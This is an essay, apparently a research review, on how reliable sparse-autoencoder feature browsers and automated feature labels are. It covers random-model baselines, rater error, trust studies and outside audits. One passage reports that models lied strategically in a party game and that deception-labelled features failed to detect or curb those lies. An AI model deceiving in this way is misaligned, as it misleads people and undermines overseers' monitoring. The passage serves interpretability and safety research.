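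*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample of features with their labels and top examples. One feature is active on the word "trainers", and its label, written by a language model, begins with nouns for people who train others. The first of the three examples is about a tennis club where trainers help the players. The second lists "task trainers" among simulation products, and the third advertises sports shoes. Someone who saw only the examples would probably say that the feature responds to the word "trainers", whatever it means. Someone who read the label first may see that it fits the tennis club example and only skim the other two.

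A slanted title can influence what people remember of a chart. Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2019), in *Trust and Recall of Information across Varying Degrees of Title-Visualization Misalignment*, gave people charts with titles that either stressed something other than what the chart emphasised or contradicted the chart. When participants recalled the chart's message, their answers matched the title more often than the chart. More people noticed a bias when the title contradicted the chart, but most participants still thought the charts impartial.

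A feature's label is not a chart title, and a reader who came to check a paper is probably more suspicious than the average participant. If the result carries over at all, though, the most dangerous labels are the ones that are slightly wrong. A reader is likely to object if a page about cats has the label "tax law". She is less likely to object to "people who train others" when one example in three is about exactly that. (Hiding the label until she has written her own would remove this problem.)

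### Labels that nothing could contradict

Another feature in Heap and colleagues' sample activates on the letters "lat". Its top examples include a *Los Angeles Times* web address, the word "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. The automatic label describes common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives "found in various contexts", including places, people, organisations, time and concepts. No English text could contradict this description, so a reader who checks the examples one by one will find that they all fit.

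Ten examples that fit a label are weaker evidence for it when many random passages would fit too. If the label fits 90% of random passages, ten passages chosen without regard to the feature would all fit with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. If it fits only 5%, the probability is less than one in a trillion. The reader sees a page of matching examples in both cases, and the page doesn't show how often the label fits random passages.

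Some labels look specific but can be stretched to fit unrelated examples. One feature is active on "Stark", but its label is about individuals or entities with authority over something. Its examples mention an orchestra in Starkville, a lighting company called Stark Raving Solutions and the Marvel character Tony Stark. A patient reader could just about make the label fit, since Tony Stark runs a company and an orchestra has a conductor. This is the same mistake as the brown-rat DNA in the April Fools' post, except that here a language model stretched the explanation and the reader only has to accept it.

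People also write vague labels. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked participants to name the concept shared by five images that strongly activate a feature of a vision model. The researchers excluded very unspecific answers from their analysis. That makes sense for testing good labels, but a public website doesn't filter out vague ones.

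### Rivals that fit every example

A label can be specific, fit every example on the page and still be wrong, because another explanation fits them too. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Language models often continue a repeated phrase the way it went the first time. If "blackboard" appears early in a text and "black" appears again later, the model tends to predict "board". The researchers found a feature that seemed to be active exactly on the second "black".

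They considered two rival explanations. The feature might respond to any repeated phrase, and "board" might just be common among its top examples. Or it might be active whenever the model predicts "board" next, for whatever reason. Every example of the repeated phrase also fits the second explanation, so those examples could not rule it out.

To test the first rival explanation, they ran random repeated text through the model, and the feature was active only where "board" was due to repeat. For the second, they wrote a sentence in which a student runs her fingernails "on a chalk". The obvious next word is "board", but the feature was inactive. When they mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the sentence, the feature became active. Both tests depend on texts where a wrong explanation predicts activity but the feature is inactive. A dashboard built from activating examples contains no such texts.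 This is also why features with clean dashboard pages can fail most of the tests in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*.

The reader also has to think of the rival explanation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a related difficulty in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted an irrelevant cue in training images to produce models that verifiably relied on it, then tested whether three common kinds of explanation would reveal the cue to someone who did not know what it was. The explanations were ineffective, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Some also pointed to a cue when the model did not use it.

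Although none of those explanations was a feature browser, text has its own equivalents of a background blur, such as a word's position in a passage or whether the passage came from a forum or a news site. A feature labelled "references to cats" might respond mainly to short, chatty posts, many of which happen to mention cats. A reader thinking about animals has no reason to check how long the posts are.

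### A browser for a model with shuffled weights

Readers can draw a wrong conclusion from a correct label. A feature may be active on exactly the texts its label describes, yet reflect a pattern in the texts rather than anything the model has learned. Every word in a language is such a pattern. Bricken and colleagues raised this possibility themselves and published a second set of features so that readers could investigate it.

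*Towards Monosemanticity* describes a test in which the researchers shuffled the numbers inside each of their trained one-layer model's weight matrices (the tables of numbers that training adjusts), erasing what the model had learned. They then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the shuffled model and put its features online. Many features responded to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary subsets of familiar contexts, such as program code. The researchers could not find sensible interpretations for the features that responded to more than one token, and they invited readers to look for themselves. They concluded that training gives a model's activity a richer structure than the dataset's words alone have.

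This is an unusually good use of a browser because it shows readers what an untrained model's features look like, so they can compare them with the trained model's. Still, the judgement was informal, and the people who made it presumably knew which model they were looking at.

Heap and colleagues ran a much larger comparison two years later, with automated scores instead of people. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

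| Version | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Trained | Left the model as it was |
| Randomised throughout | Replaced all parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance |
| Randomised except for the embeddings | Did the same, but kept the vectors that stand for tokens at the model's input and output |
| Step 0 | Took the model as it was before any training |
| Control | Kept the trained model, but gave a token a new random vector each time it appeared |

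For each version, the researchers trained SAEs at several layers on 100 million tokens, with 64 times as many features as the layer has dimensions. They drew 100 random features from each SAE, and Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each feature from its examples. In a test the researchers call fuzzing, the model was then given passages with some tokens marked and had to decide from the label alone whether those were the tokens that activated the feature. The score is the chance that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect labels give 1.

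For the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The control stayed near chance, which shows that the test does not give good scores to everything. A feature needs something consistent to respond to, and each word still has a consistent vector in the randomised models. The pattern held under several changes to the set-up, including ten times as much SAE training data for two of the models. In the smallest model, however, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

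### Why random models have readable features

A line of algebra suggests how this can happen. Let z be a long list that records which of many rare things, such as particular words, are present in a text. Most of its entries are zero. If the model's input is x = Dz, where D gives each rare thing a direction, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The random step changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the list z the same. An SAE looks for a few active directions that add up to the activity, so it can still find the same words afterwards. Real models also contain steps that are not simple multiplication. Heap and colleagues ran small experiments in which random networks with such steps seemed to preserve this structure or even strengthen it, but they do not claim to know which effect is responsible in Pythia.

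They also measured a difference between the models that the scores had missed. For each feature they took the total activation on each distinct token across its top examples, and calculated the entropy

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

where p_t is the share of the total that falls on token t. A feature that is active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0. One that is equally active on eight different words has an entropy of 3, with logarithms to base 2. In the trained models entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the randomised models it was mostly lower and did not rise in this way. Only the trained model had features that were both spread over many tokens and well explained by their labels.

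Both studies found that SAEs on random models produce many single-token features, and that trained models have richer ones. They differ on whether automated scores distinguish trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues report that the scores in Bricken and colleagues' study separated a trained one-layer model from a random one quite well. Model size may explain much of the difference, since the gap in scores between trained and random Pythia models was also wider for small models. Bricken and colleagues also used a harder test, in which Claude predicted how active a feature would be across its whole range rather than spotting wrongly marked tokens.

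Neither study shows that people would confuse trained models with random ones. But a page for a single-token feature looks perfect, and a visitor who checks whether pages are clean is applying roughly the same test as the automated score. Suppose 80% of a trained model's pages look clean and 70% of a random model's do (both figures are invented). Ten clean pages in a row would multiply the odds that the model is trained by only (0.8/0.7)^10, or about 3.8. If the visitor instead looked for pages where one idea covers many different words, and these made up, say, 40% of a trained model's pages and 5% of a random model's, a single such page would multiply the odds by 8. The "trainers" feature came from a Pythia model at step 0, and the "lat" and "Stark" features came from randomised models.

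The output tokens on a dashboard help readers recognise a wrong explanation, because the SAE's training does not use them. Bricken and colleagues therefore argue that any sensible pattern in a feature's effects on the output must come from the model. When they gave Claude a feature's label and asked which tokens the feature makes more likely, it was right 74% of the time on average. The average was 58% for neurons, and guessing would give 50%. Readers can make a similar check by comparing a feature's examples with the tokens it makes more likely.

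### Random parts in the SAE itself

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later randomised part of the SAE rather than the language model. It mainly used Gemma 2 2B, for which its SAEs had 73,728 features. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the features' directions. The researchers made three restricted kinds of SAE. In the first, the decoder directions were random and fixed. In the second, they could move slightly from their random starting points. In the third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so training could adjust only each feature's activation threshold and decoder direction.

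GPT-4o mini labelled 200 randomly chosen features from each SAE, using up to 15 of each feature's strongest examples. It then used the label to predict whether the feature was active in each of 100 passages, half of which activated it. Guessing scores 0.5 on this test. With one common SAE design, fully trained features averaged 0.90, and features whose directions could change only slightly during training averaged 0.88. With a random encoder, roughly 30% of features still scored above 0.7.

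The 0.88 is less surprising than it sounds. "A little" meant that each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction of length one can do that and still have a learned part, at right angles to the random part, of length up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. That is large in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular. The encoder was also free to learn.

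The random encoder is a harsher test, and more relevant to a browser. Nobody trained its features to respond to anything in particular, yet Korznikov and colleagues include one among their printed examples of readable, abstract features. They chose those examples from the best-scoring features, which is fair when the claim is only that such features exist. Among tens of thousands of random directions in a trained model, some will match a recognisable topic by chance. Their existence is a problem for a browser, because a visitor who landed on one would see a tidy page with no sign that its encoder weights were random.

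Readers can't rely on how well the SAE reconstructs the model's activity either. In an artificial dataset with 3,200 known features of varying frequency, three of the four SAE designs tested recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, while explaining 71% of the variance. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. This distinction is right, since good features may pass a test for good reasons even if random features can pass it too.

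### When experts rate the pages

Experienced raters presumably do better than casual visitors, but they don't claim to be reliable. Kissane and colleagues rated SAEs in several language models by examining 30 random live features from each. Two of the authors looked at the pages together. For each feature, they viewed the 20 strongest examples, random examples from lower activation ranges and the output tokens, and accepted the feature only if they saw a clear pattern throughout. In GPT-2 Small, they accepted 60% to 97% of features, depending on the layer, and 80% on average.

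They expect errors in both directions. A rater may be overconfident about a feature that mixes several concepts, or may miss an abstract pattern that is hard to see on a dashboard. They print a 95% interval for each layer, such as 61% to 92% for a layer where they accepted 80% of the sampled features. The intervals account for chance in which 30 features they sampled, but not for mistakes in judging them.

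The mistakes can matter as much as the luck. Let t be the true share of good features, a the chance that a rater accepts a good feature, and b the chance that she accepts a bad one. The share she accepts is

t × a + (1 − t) × b

Turned round, this gives t = (accepted share − b) / (a − b). Both raters below accept 80% of features, and the error rates are invented:

| Rater | Accepts good features | Accepts bad features | True share of good features |
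|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 85% | 5% | 94% |
| Lenient | 95% | 50% | 67% |

Opening more pages would not bring these two answers closer together. To find out how often she accepts a bad feature, a reader would have to rate some pages that somebody else knows to be bad. Her background matters too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but opaque to experts in its subject, or the reverse. A chemist and a machine learning student could disagree about a feature for reaction conditions, and either might be right.

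### Tasks that people do well

People can still learn from examples. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested how well people can predict what a unit in a vision network responds to in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for the unit, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time with natural photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images of the kind that OpenAI's Microscope displayed, where guessing would give 50%. The advantage of photographs held for experts and lay people, and for randomly picked units as well as hand-picked ones.

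This is evidence that people can extract a rule from a page of examples and apply it to something new, but the task was close to the easiest version. Participants saw no misleading label and only had to pick the strongly activating image out of two. A reader checking a feature needs to notice when the weak activations are about something else, or when a narrower rule would fit better. Someone could score 92% on the image task with a label that is a bit too broad, because a broad label is usually enough to pick the right image.

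There is less evidence about language models. In *C²R* (2026), a paper on training better SAEs, three annotators repeated the work of an automated scorer, GPT-5 mini, on 30 features from Gemma 2 2B. Each made 450 predictions about where features would be active. Their predictions matched the scorer's 97.3% of the time, and the scores calculated from the human and automated predictions had a correlation of 0.74. This suggests that a person given a feature's examples reaches much the same conclusions as a language model. It doesn't show that the conclusions are correct, since both could make the same mistakes. The 97.3% may also overstate how similar their judgement is. If a feature were inactive in nine passages out of ten, two judges who always answered "inactive" would agree every time.

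In their work on vision models, Chiaburu and colleagues ran a user study that started with 21 people and covered two features the researchers had chosen. Participants named a concept and then predicted activations, and the researchers take the results as support for their automated score. They also compared that score with the usual measures of SAE quality across datasets and models, and the measures correlated neither with the score nor with one another. Readers who pick features by different published quality scores may therefore get rather different sets.

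Larger studies of people are possible. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used crowdworkers to compare five methods for explaining the neurons of vision models. It selected images by importance sampling, which favours the most informative cases and then corrects for the resulting bias. This cut the amount of labelling about thirtyfold, and a statistical method for combining several people's answers gave a further fivefold saving. Together they cut the estimated cost from $108,000 to $720. The study was designed to rank explanation methods, but a similar design could measure how often people accept a wrong label on a dashboard, at a similarly low cost.

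### Confidence without better judgement

A browser gives a false sense of transparency if it makes readers more confident without making them better at telling right explanations from wrong ones. Suppose readers who see only a paper are 60% confident in its labels, whether right or wrong. After an hour in the browser, they are 80% confident in the right labels and 75% confident in the wrong ones. They would feel that they had learned a great deal, and a survey would show that their trust had risen. But nearly all of the increase would be unrelated to whether the labels were right, because readers would be only five points more confident in the right labels than in the wrong ones.

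*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, predicts that transparency into a network will help end users trust it to the right degree, and that auditors who can probe the network directly will find rare but serious errors more often. Both predictions could well turn out to be true, but studies of people using other explanation tools give some reason to doubt that access alone will produce these benefits.

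Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use two popular tools that show how much each input contributed to a model's predictions, and surveyed 197 more. The tools were meant to help them find common problems in data and models. Many participants over-trusted and misused the tools, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Experience with data therefore does not seem to be enough to read such charts correctly. A feature's page has more parts than those charts, and some, such as the activation histogram, are easy to misread.

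Readers may find an explanation reassuring even when it has no content. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues had 30 people use a prototype app that recommended food. One group got no explanations, another got real ones, and a third got explanations that conveyed no information. People given the empty explanations reported about as much trust as those given real ones. Such a small study is only suggestive. Still, the label for "lat" is about as close to an empty explanation as a feature browser gets, and it has the same form as a good one.

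A more recent paper, *NeuroViz* (2026), presents a tool that displays a neural network's calculations as it trains, and compares it with six others. Participants gave it the highest trust rating of the seven and expressed more confidence in tools that exposed internal operations. Nothing suggests that the displays were wrong, so that confidence may have been justified, but the ratings don't show whether participants would have trusted wrong displays just as much. To find out, researchers would have to show people wrong displays and see whether trust fell.

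No published study seems to have planted wrong explanations in a feature browser to see whether readers notice them. The closest is a pilot by Kerrigan and colleagues, in which five doctoral students explored the SAE features of a model that sorts news articles by topic. After a tutorial and a practice session, the students had 30 minutes to explore freely, with a few suggested questions, including whether any features were surprising or unintuitive. The researchers were testing the tool's usability and planted no wrong labels.

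The results are mildly encouraging, because some participants admitted when they could not interpret a feature or reproduce its behaviour with their own text, instead of inventing an explanation for every feature. One called the dashboard a nice tool that would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs". But the dashboard caused part of the difficulty. When a user copied a snippet from the examples into the test box, the activations could change because the surrounding words were missing. A participant who saw the feature stop activating could not tell whether her explanation was wrong, the SAE was poor or the snippet was too short. Kerrigan and colleagues concluded that users need better ways to evaluate their own understanding of a feature.

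## What outside readers have found with public browsers and figures

The best evidence of whether readers notice errors in a feature browser is what they have published, because nobody has tested them by planting wrong labels. Since 2023, outsiders have used public pages and figures to check various claims. Some checks required only what was on the screen, while others required running new text or training new models.

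### Problems visible on the page

In June 2024, soon after Templeton and colleagues described their Golden Gate Bridge feature, a researcher who posts as Robert_AIZI objected to the feature's name in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*. He used a histogram from their paper that showed, at each activation level, how an automated grader had scored examples of the feature's activity, from 0 for text unrelated to the bridge to 3 for text clearly about it. He separated weak activations from strong ones by eye and estimated that at least 90% of all activations, possibly 99%, were weak. By this estimate, fewer than 10% of the feature's activations are on text clearly about the bridge, and the median activation is on text that counts as irrelevant by the paper's own scores.

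He needed no new computation, because the published figure already contained the evidence against the name. He accepted that the feature does correspond to the bridge at very high activations. Templeton and colleagues had themselves written that the feature becomes less specific as its activation weakens, and that it seems to be weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The two sides therefore agreed about the data but disagreed about whether a name that fits only the strongest activations gives readers "a false sense of security". He asked Anthropic to print, beside each group of examples in its browser, the share of activations that the group represents, so that readers could correct for interval sampling without estimating the shares from a chart.

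One of his co-authors objected in the comments that activation strength matters, since removing weak activations harms a model's predictions less than removing strong ones. The co-author preferred to measure the share of the feature's total activation that falls on the bridge, as Bricken and colleagues did for Arabic. But the co-author also pointed out that several weakly active features might together represent something like deception, which a reader who looked only at strong activations would miss.

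The post also shows how a published list can mislead a careful reader. Robert_AIZI took 22 safety-related features listed for the smallest of the three SAEs and looked for counterparts in the list for the largest. He found counterparts for 7, including one about biological weapons, but none for the other 15, which included features about phishing and political revolution. He concluded that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features. A commenter replied that the lists were probably not exhaustive, and was 80% confident that some of the missing features would turn up in the largest SAE if outsiders could explore its full map. Robert_AIZI agreed that this was plausible.

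The objection is strong. If all 22 features recurred in the larger SAE but the authors listed only a third of its safety-related features, about 7 of the 22 would appear on the list. His count therefore doesn't show whether the missing features are absent from the SAE or were left off the list. A complete, searchable browser could have settled this.

The paper reports that for 82% of the features sampled, even the most closely correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, which it treats as low. Robert_AIZI also ran a short simulation of unrelated signals and never got a correlation above 0.02. Theory gives a similar figure. Over 100,000 tokens, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 1/√100,000, or 0.003, and the largest of 240,000 of them should be about five times that, or 0.016. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore far higher than independent noise would produce. It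 is still low in the sense relevant to the paper, because a neuron with that correlation accounts for only 0.3², or 9%, of the variation in the feature.

Another reader of the same paper published notes on individual features. A feature for Rwanda was not active on the word "Rwanda", and one for Los Angeles was more active on the tokens after the city's telephone codes than on the codes themselves. The reader also praised a feature for Abraham Lincoln as remarkably clean. These observations came directly from the published examples. The points about Rwanda and Los Angeles are questions more than refutations, since a feature could represent a country without being active on its name.

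Soon after Neuronpedia launched in 2023, a visitor opened the first neuron the site offered. Its automatic label was about words that express personal emotions or feelings, which did not fit the examples at all. The visitor could not think of a better label and suspected that single neurons were the wrong thing to explain. Someone else guessed that the neuron responded to words at or after articles and possessives.

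The visitor said the neuron was not very cherry-picked, because it was the first to appear. That is a fair point, but at 95% confidence, one bad label in one draw shows only that at least 5% of the labels are bad.

By May 2024, users had left about fifty comments on Neuronpedia. One user thought the label "historical" was too broad for a direction that was active on Greek and Persian figures. Another suspected that a unit responded to "the" in titles, and tested it with a sentence about two characters from the game Diablo, "the Archangel of Fate" and "the Elder". The unit was active on both, though very weakly on the second. Several people wrote only that a neuron was a polysemantic mess. Some users notice bad labels, but most comments address only one label each and have no bearing on any paper's conclusions.

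### Findings that needed the reader's own text

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether features with labels about deception were active when a model lied. They wrote the transcript of an invented party game in which the model is secretly the leader of the fascist side. The other players demand to know which side it is on, and lying is the easiest way to win. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

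The researchers then examined such lies with Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma models. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the examples. Only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, they used a public tool from the company Goodfire to turn more than 100 deception-related features up or down. The model kept lying, although turning down features related to bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

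This result is a reason not to search a browser for "deception" and use the features it returns as a lie detector. It is weaker evidence that the labels are wrong. A feature labelled "deception and betrayal" might respond to stories about deceitful people but play no part when the model itself lies. Its page would then be accurate, and the reader would be wrong to infer that the feature detects the model's own lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and some of the 38 models played the game only twice.

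In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested Anthropic's claims more broadly. They examined whether SAEs produce interpretable features, and whether changing those features changes a model's output as their labels suggest. They had no access to Claude's internals, so they used Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of SAEs with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers. They used Neuronpedia to look up feature labels, run their own texts and steer the model, which means forcing a feature up or down while the model generates text. A steering coefficient sets the size of the change, and zero leaves the model unchanged.

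They began by repeating Anthropic's basic results, and succeeded. They found a coffee feature that was active on a passage about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and more active the more closely a sentence concerned coffee. Features for regret, for "would have" and for lists also behaved as labelled. Then they found some that did not:

| Label | What the feature responded to | Effect of steering |
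|---|---|---|
| "mentions of coffee and related terms" | Coffee words in three languages | At 2, the model's favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee |
| "references to coffee" | The letters "coff", including in "coffin" | At −20, a text about a funeral used words such as "casket" and avoided "coffin" |
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | The letters "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" | Other words containing "mor" changed too |
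| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | "Exposure" in any sense, including photography | At −10, the word disappeared from a text about camera settings |

Another feature, labeled as being about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", was active on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" alone. Ronge and colleagues found these mismatches by writing near misses and running them. A reader of a stored page would have noticed the coffin problem only if the page's examples happened to include a coffin.

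They also tested five features from one layer whose labels all mention coffee. For each feature, they chose ten words or phrases that fit its label especially well, such as "WiFi" for the one about café culture. The matching feature scored highest on only two of the five lists, compared with an average of one for random matching. The labels were therefore a poor guide to how the five features differed.

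One of their findings was that a feature labelled as references to climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens. Anyone who read the density on the feature's page could have seen that the label was wrong, without testing the feature on new text.

Steering was erratic in some cases. Without steering, the model named baseball as its favourite sport. A tennis feature changed the answer to soccer at a coefficient of 1 and to tennis only at 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health made the model name coffee as its favourite drink at 5, but tea at 6 and 8, and at 8 its grammar began to fail. With a pigeon feature turned up, the model gave the American robin as its example of a bird at every coefficient tried. These results are suggestive, but Ronge and colleagues fixed the random seed, so each is a single sample. Even slight steering can change which word the model samples, so the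 switch from baseball to soccer may have nothing to do with tennis.

They also chose their own examples, and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They argue that even a few easily found failures matter if people want to rely on the method for safety. That is reasonable, but their examples leave the share of bad labels unknown, as a display of good features would.

It is unclear how far these results apply to Claude. Ronge and colleagues assume that different models learn similar features, and describe their results as at best indicative of Anthropic's. Anthropic's largest SAE had about a thousand times as many features as each of theirs, and might well separate coffee from coffins. The "coff" feature also comes from one of Llama's last layers, close to the output, where a feature tied to particular letters is less surprising, while Anthropic used a middle layer. The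 Morocco feature, however, comes from the middle of Llama. The results give readers good reason to test automatic labels with near misses, but they do not show that any particular label in Anthropic's paper is wrong.

### Checks that needed new computation

OpenAI published labels, written by GPT-4, for about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Huang, Geiger and colleagues, a group based mainly at Stanford, audited a sample of these labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 labels with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.8. Those 1,700 were the top 0.6% of all the labels, so the sample favored the method.

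For each label, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that fit it, and the researchers put these into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the label. In these tests, the neurons were active on an average of 64% of the items that fit their labels (precision, in the paper's terms), and an average of 50% of the items that activated them fit the labels (recall). For instance, a neuron with a label about days of the week was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence.

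Among these 300 labels, a higher automated score did not mean a more accurate label. Huang and colleagues explain that the score used only ten passages per neuron, five with very strong activations and five random ones. For example, a neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the label "2000 and 2001". If "2001" occurs in one passage in a thousand, the chance that at least one of the five random passages contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The label would nearly always get a perfect score, although the neuron is inactive on half of what the label describes.

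The researchers also tested whether the neurons influence the output as their labels suggest. For example, they ran the prompt "The year after Y is" with one year, but set a neuron's activation to the value it had with another year. If the model used that neuron to represent the year, the answer should have changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons influence the output in this way. A feature browser could not have shown this, because the test requires changing the model's internal activity.

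A more recent check concerns diagrams that looked convincing. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained small language models in which most of the connections are zero. They then pruned away everything a model did not need for one narrow task, often leaving a circuit simple enough to draw on a whiteboard. They released the models, the pruned circuits and code for viewing them. Neuronpedia's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* lets visitors browse the models' neurons.

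Drori, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, trained similar models and described the results in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026). He largely confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits than ordinary ones, and also found the circuits readable. He then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 parts. A readable circuit that does a task well is therefore weak evidence that the original model works that way.

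In another of Drori's tasks, the model must continue a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The two people in the prompts used for pruning were always of opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that matched the first person's sex or the one that didn't match the second's. When both people were of the same sex, the original model still gave the right answer a probability of 81% on average, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and many of the resulting circuits got almost every same-sex sentence wrong.

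Some of the differences are visible in a viewer Drori built, which shows each part's activations in both the pruned and the original model. One part responded to women's names in the pruned model and to men's names in the original. A reader who saw only the pruned circuit would find nothing wrong with it. But Drori removed parts of the model by setting them to zero, whereas OpenAI's researchers set them to their average values, which he thinks may be more faithful. His results are a reason to test the published circuits, but they don't prove that the circuits are wrong.

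Outsiders have also found support for published claims. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) follows up Anthropic's graph for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It studies the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on 50 questions of the same kind. Its circuit for the Dallas question has groups of neurons for capitals, Texas and Dallas, although one neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the labelling of such graphs, uses the same questions and describes the circuitry as very similar to Anthropic's. Together with the earlier result for Gemma, these findings make it likely that language models commonly look up the state first when answering such questions, and not just on one well-chosen prompt, but they don't verify Anthropic's graph of Claude.

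*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests cross-layer transcoders, the tool behind Anthropic's graphs, on a toy model whose workings the researchers knew. The tool sometimes replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers. This error would hide an intermediate step, such as Texas in the Dallas graph, so it casts more doubt on graphs that show no intermediate step than on the Dallas graph. Readers could not discover the error by clicking through a graph, because the same tool produces the graph.

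### What browsing alone revealed

| Outside check | What it required | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, on the bridge | Published figure | Name fits only strong activations |
| Notes on the Rwanda and Los Angeles features | Published examples | Doubts about two labels |
| First neuron opened on Neuronpedia | One page | Label did not fit |
| User comments on Neuronpedia | Pages, sometimes with own text | Many complaints, some praise |
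| DeLeeuw and colleagues | Own text and steering in public tools | "Deception" features mostly inactive during lies |
| Ronge and colleagues | Own text and steering in public tools | Basic results confirmed, some labels wrong |
| Huang and colleagues | New test sentences and interventions | High-scoring labels often wrong |
| *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and *ADAG* | New tracing in another model | Dallas mechanism found again |
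| Drori | New training and pruning | Smaller circuits confirmed, faithfulness in doubt |

Three of these nine checks relied only on published material. All three found labels that fitted poorly, but none overturned a paper's main conclusion. Outsiders seriously challenged the larger claims, about whether a feature or circuit does what its description suggests, only when they ran new tests. Two of those tests were done with public tools by people who had not trained their own SAE.

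None of these accounts mentions researchers correcting their own paper in response to an outside reader. Ronge and colleagues note that Marks and colleagues once described their tasks as "non-cherry-picked" and dropped the phrase in a 2025 update, but nothing indicates that a browser user prompted the change.

Outside readers got quicker results at Neuronpedia's launch, when the site's creator, Johnny Lin, opened a discussion to ask for feedback. A researcher pointed out that apostrophes appeared on the site as two unknown characters, and Lin fixed the display. Others suggested hiding existing labels until a user had written their own, to reduce confirmation bias. Lin was interested, but said he showed them to avoid a clutter of near-identical labels.

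### Pages without comments

Most features have had no such discussion. For example, Neuronpedia shows "No Comments" on the pages for two features from the set of SAEs that Ronge and colleagues used. One feature is labelled "instances of the word 'comment' and its variations", and the other is for the name "Wright".

This silence could mean that people examined the features and found nothing wrong, or that nobody looked. Readers could have asked about the first page, where " commenting" tops the list of output tokens that the feature makes less likely. There may be a harmless explanation, such as that a text seldom uses "commenting" right after "comment". A careful reader might have mentioned it, though one who was satisfied would have had no reason to write anything. Only a record of who opened the page and what they tested could show which explanation for the silence is right.

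## Turning browsing into a test

A visitor who opens a feature's page, finds nothing wrong and leaves adds nothing to what others know about it. If she writes down a prediction, checks it and publishes the result, she produces useful evidence even if the page passes the check. An ordinary feature browser would need some changes to make this practical.

### Changes to the browser

Visitors mostly open pages that a paper links to or that other people have shared, so a browser could open on a random feature by default. That isn't enough for a test, because a reader can keep drawing until she gets a sample she likes. If exactly half of an SAE's features are good, a random 30 will include at least 20 good ones about 5% of the time. Someone who quietly draws ten samples has a 40% chance of getting at least one with 20 or more. A published seed, the starting number for a random number generator,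 prevents this. The same seed always produces the same list, so anyone can check which features the reader should have opened. The seed should come from something that neither she nor the authors control, such as next week's lottery numbers.

On each page, the browser could draw examples in proportion to how often they occur. Weak activations would then appear at their true frequency, and readers would not need the interval shares that Robert_AIZI asked Anthropic to print. But strong activations could almost vanish from the page. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found a similar trade-off in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* when they varied the examples given to a labelling model. Labels based on the strongest examples were concise but did not cover the rest, while labels based on the whole range were sometimes too broad to be useful. A page could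 therefore show a proportional sample first and the strongest examples below it, under a separate heading.

In 2023, users suggested that Neuronpedia hide each label until the reader has typed her own guess. This would reduce bias, and the guesses would also help check the label. If ten readers independently write "words containing 'coff'" and the label is "coffee", the label is probably wrong.

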